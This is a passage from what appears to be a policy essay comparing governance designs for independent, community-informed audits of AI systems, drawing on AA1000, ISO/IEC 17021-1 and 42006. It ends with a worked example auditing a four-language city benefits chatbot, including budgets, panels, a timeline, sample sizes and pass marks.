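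The design is expensive because it needs a public authority with legal powers and technical staff. It can also fail where one group's work depends on another's. Applicants might set a criterion the auditor cannot measure, or the auditor might report a finding the regulator has no power to act on. All three should therefore meet before the criteria are final.

The design fails completely if the public authority is also the auditee, as in Amsterdam. A regulator at another level of government would then have to make the decision.

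### Auditing the auditee's own consultation

An auditor can also examine how well the auditee consulted people. AccountAbility, a standards and consulting firm, publishes the AA1000 standards, which assurance providers use to check companies' sustainability reports. One of the standards' four principles, inclusivity, is that "people should have a say in the decisions that impact them". The other three concern identifying the topics that matter, acting on them openly, and being accountable for the organisation's effects.

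AccountAbility's *Guidance on Assuring GHG Emissions with AA1000AS v3* (2024) describes two types of engagement. In Type 1, the provider checks only whether the organisation follows the principles. In Type 2, the provider also checks the quality and reliability of particular information, such as greenhouse gas emissions figures. Either type can give high assurance, based on extensive evidence, or moderate assurance, based on limited evidence.

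Although AA1000 is not an AI standard, its method would transfer easily. The auditor would ask the hiring-tool vendor whom it consulted, how it chose them, what they proposed and how it replied, then call some participants to check the vendor's answers. In the equivalent of a Type 2 engagement, the auditor would also verify the vendor's published error rates.

Having the auditor judge every consultation by the same questions eases the conflict between local criteria and comparable results, because applicants in two towns can still ask for different things. This approach is also fairly cheap, since the auditee does most of the consulting. Providers need a licence, and AccountAbility's *AA1000 Assurance Standard* page says the firm charges for each engagement.

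A Type 1 engagement would not catch a company that consults people well but still sells a bad product. For example, a vendor might listen carefully to applicants' views on writing style while its tool wrongly rejects half of the women who apply.

The auditee also keeps a lot of influence. In a Type 2 engagement, the provider and the auditee agree on the criteria for the information, although AccountAbility prefers generally accepted public criteria. AccountAbility sells evaluations of how well organisations meet its own standard for engaging stakeholders. A firm that earns money from both a standard and advice on meeting it has some reason to keep the standard easy to meet.

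The evidence from sustainability reporting is mixed. Edgley, Jones and Solomon (2010) interviewed 20 accountants and consultants who assure social and environmental reports. They found that managers still captured the process to some extent, but that assurers were including stakeholders more as the practice matured. The interviewees were describing their own work, so they may have described it too favorably.

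The results from South Africa are worse. Lemma (2023), in *Sustainability assurance and corporate environmental accountability*, found "total" capture, by both managers and the profession, partly because the objective and scope of the work were so malleable. Neither study isolates the effect of AA1000, but together they are a good reason not to rely on this design alone.

### Letting outsiders guard the auditor's impartiality

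Certification standards use outsiders differently, to watch the auditor. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires a certification body to consult interested parties about threats to its impartiality. The consultation must be balanced, "with no single interest predominating". The parties can include the body's staff and clients, its clients' customers, trade associations, regulators and consumer organisations.

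A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives the example of a certification body that charges extra for a faster decision. The outsiders could conclude that this fee threatens its impartiality. In the hiring case, a consumer group might object that the certification body gets half its income from one vendor.

In its final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO/IEC (2025) applied the same impartiality rules to bodies that certify AI management systems. The published standard also contains stricter rules for AI. According to NABCB, a certification body may not:

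- advise these clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk;
- carry out their internal audits;
- outsource the certification work to another organisation.

Its auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. This rule protects against self-review more strongly than the Digital Services Act does.

None of these rules gives affected people a say in what the auditor tests. The consultation covers only impartiality. The main criteria come from ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and the certification body sets the scope and criteria after discussing them with the client. The client can object to individual auditors and receives the audit report, most of which stays confidential.

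One requirement does concern affected people. The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to them back to the management system. A rejected applicant can also complain to the certification body, but the body decides with the client and the applicant how much of the complaint to make public.

This design therefore does more for independence than for community input. It requires little, perhaps a few meetings a year, but is easy to do badly. An earlier version of the general standard required a committee to safeguard impartiality, and the current version makes one optional. European Accreditation's *Competence criteria and evaluation for members of committee for safeguarding impartiality* (2025) explains that members do not normally have to meet set competence criteria. Accreditors can enforce only the requirement for effective, balanced consultation. A trade association's lawyer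 and a volunteer from a tenants' group could have equal seats but very different knowledge of how audits work.

The rules for certifying products are firmer. European Accreditation's *ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality* states that the certification body must identify and invite significantly interested parties, and that its own personnel count as a single interest. But invited parties may decide that taking part is not worthwhile. In 2020 the campaign group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a joint body of companies and civil society groups, citing an "increasingly smaller role for civil society".

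Other industries have long used these rules, which shows that the rules are practical, but not that the consultation changes what auditors do. ISO/IEC 42006 dates only from July 2025, so there is little evidence yet from its use in AI. Some such check is clearly needed. BSI, the UK's standards body, reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of these services.

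### Paying everyone from a common fund

The last design extends the central payment used in Gujarat to community participants. Every organisation that needs an audit pays into a fund. An independent administrator assigns the auditors and pays them and the community participants fixed fees from it, so the vendor has no financial hold over either group.

Brundage and colleagues also want people to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the organizations they audit. This would require a levy and an office to run the fund.

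The administrator could start to favour auditors and community groups who cause no trouble, but drawing auditors by lot and publishing every payment would reduce this risk. The fund should also reserve a share for participants, because otherwise an auditor who runs over budget could use up the participants' money. Payments into the fund must be compulsory, or the companies with the most to hide will stay out.

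The Gujarat experiment supports the part of this design that concerns auditors, but it did not test paying affected people.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Procedural regularity | Harm mitigation | Operational independence | Community input | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the criteria after community input | Strong | Moderate, since late discoveries may have to wait | Depends on who appoints and pays | Strong | For parts only |
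| Split the roles | Fairly strong | Strong if the authority can act | Fairly strong | Strong on criteria, none on the verdict | From certification and Gujarat, without the community's part |
| Audit the consultation | Fairly strong | Weak unless the auditor also tests the product | Weak | Moderate, and through the auditee | Mixed, from sustainability reports |
| Consult outsiders on impartiality | Fairly strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Wide use, but little on its effects |
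| Use a common fund | Little direct effect | Indirect | Strong on money | Moderate, since more people can afford to take part | Strong for auditors, none for participants |

The designs are compatible because they govern different parts of an audit. The example below combines closed criteria, split roles and a common fund. Adding the other two designs would be useful, but would not make up for leaving out any of these three.

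### A benefits chatbot in four languages

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and handles 100,000 conversations a year: 82,000 in English, 10,000 in Polish, 6,000 in Bengali and 2,000 in Somali.

The city is the auditee, and its contract requires the chatbot's vendor to cooperate. A regional audit office takes a list of accredited firms, removes those with ties to the city or the vendor, and picks the auditor at random from the rest. A separate regional regulator, which can suspend the chatbot, decides what happens after the audit.

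Ten cities with similar chatbots pay a total of £1.5 million a year into a fund, which spends £150,000 on each audit:

- £90,000 for the auditor
- £12,000 for people who grade the chatbot's answers
- £12,000 for community participants
- £14,000 for interpreters, travel and childcare
- £15,000 for a second auditor to retest repairs
- £7,000 for investigating harms that people raise late

This comes to £1.50 per conversation. In a town with only 5,000 conversations a year, it would be £30, so small towns that use the same chatbot should share most of the testing.

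The participants form four panels of 12 people, one for each language. Eight members of each panel are chosen at random from benefit applicants who speak the language. Advice centres recruit the other four from people who gave up on the chatbot or avoid it. Each member receives £25 an hour for ten hours' work. Twelve people cannot represent everyone who speaks a language, so the auditor also accepts suggestions from anyone until the criteria are final.

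### The calendar

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The audit office draws the auditor, and the city publishes a list of decisions that participants can still change |
| 3 to 8 | The panels try the chatbot, describe harms and propose criteria |
| 9 | The auditor publishes draft criteria and answers every proposal, including those from the city and vendor |
| 10 | The criteria close at noon on Friday; the auditor keeps a copy of the chatbot and publishes a commitment to the sealed test questions |
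| 11 to 16 | The auditor runs the tests and an open search for other harms |
| 17 and 18 | The city may correct facts, and the panels write their responses |
| 20 | The auditor publishes the report and responses together |
| 22 | The regulator decides what the city must do |
| 34 | A second auditor retests the repairs |

The panels may disagree about the criteria. Suppose the Bengali panel would accept serious errors in up to 5% of answers, while the English panel would accept up to 15%. Before the criteria are final, the regulator sets a limit of 10% for all ten cities and publishes its reasons.

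### Sample sizes and the pass mark

The auditor asks the chatbot 400 questions in each language. The questions cover the same situations in every language, but native speakers write them in their own words, because a translation might be more formal than what a real applicant would type. An answer counts as seriously wrong if following it could cost someone money or make them miss a deadline.

Two bilingual benefits advisers grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. Somali-speaking advisers may be scarce and may know people on the panel, so the auditor should recruit them from another city. NABCB's checklist for the general certification standard also requires whoever chooses the audit team to consider language and culture, and to select interpreters who will not unduly influence the audit.

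A random sample of 1,600 real conversations would contain only about 32 in Somali. At an error rate of 10%, the margin of error for Somali would be about ten percentage points, compared with three points for 400 questions.

The chatbot passes in a language if no more than 28 of its 400 answers are seriously wrong. This pass mark of 7% is stricter than the 10% limit because a bad chatbot could score well by chance. A chatbot that is seriously wrong 10% of the time would pass only about once in 40 attempts, while one that is seriously wrong 5% of the time would pass about 97% of the time. With 100 questions per language, an equally strict pass mark would allow at most four serious errors, and the chatbot with the 5% error rate would fail more than half the time.

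The chatbot has to pass in all four languages, so even the better one has up to a one-in-eight chance of failing in at least one of them through bad luck. The city can ask for a retest with new questions, but only once, because otherwise it could keep retesting until the chatbot passed.

Each panel also writes 100 questions of its own. The Polish panel might ask about work done abroad, for example. These questions do not count towards the pass mark, so the cities' results stay comparable, but the city must fix any serious fault they reveal.

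### A harm that someone raises too late

In week 13, a member of the Bengali panel reports that the chatbot switches to English whenever someone mixes English words into a Bengali question. None of the criteria covers this.

The auditor logs the report with its date and uses the reserve to test 200 mixed-language questions. The result goes into a separate part of the audit report and does not change the verdict. If the fault could cause people to lose benefits, the auditor tells the regulator within two working days. The regulator can then order the city to send these conversations to a human adviser without waiting for the audit report.

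The city has 30 days to repair the fault, and the test becomes part of the criteria for all ten cities the following year. In the meantime, the chatbot could pass its audit even though many Bengali speakers cannot use it properly, so the auditor must describe the fault on the same page as the verdict. This is unsatisfactory for the Bengali speakers, but changing the pass mark in week 13 would let the city's critics, and perhaps next time the city itself, rewrite the test after seeing how the chatbot was doing.

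### Who sees what

| Who | What they may see | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The chatbot's instructions, complaints about it, and real conversations without names | The identities of people in those conversations |
| Panels | Draft criteria, and draft findings from week 17 | The sealed questions and other people's interviews |
| City and vendor | Draft criteria, and draft findings from week 17 | The sealed questions before the tests, and who told the auditor what |
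| Regulator | The full findings and test evidence | Interview recordings, unless the speaker agrees |
| Public | The published report, in all four languages | Details that could identify a participant |

The panels and the city get the draft findings on the same day, so the city cannot negotiate the wording before the panels see it. If the city merely disagrees with a conclusion, its objection appears beside the panels' responses.

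The published report includes:

- the criteria, with every proposal and the auditor's reply;
- the number of serious errors in each language, with the margin of error;
- every factual correction and every change to the plan;
- the auditor's contract and all payments from the fund;
- the panels' responses, as recordings as well as text.

The auditor also publishes half of the test questions and keeps the other half secret. Next year's auditor can reuse the secret half to measure any improvement, and replaces the published half because the vendor may have trained the chatbot on it.

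The regulator publishes its decision and reasons separately. Suppose the chatbot passes in Somali, but the Somali panel writes that its members would still prefer to speak to a person on the phone. The regulator cannot fail the chatbot for that, because no criterion covers it. The city's elected councillors can pay for a phone line, and under the audit's rules they must answer the panel publicly within 60 days.
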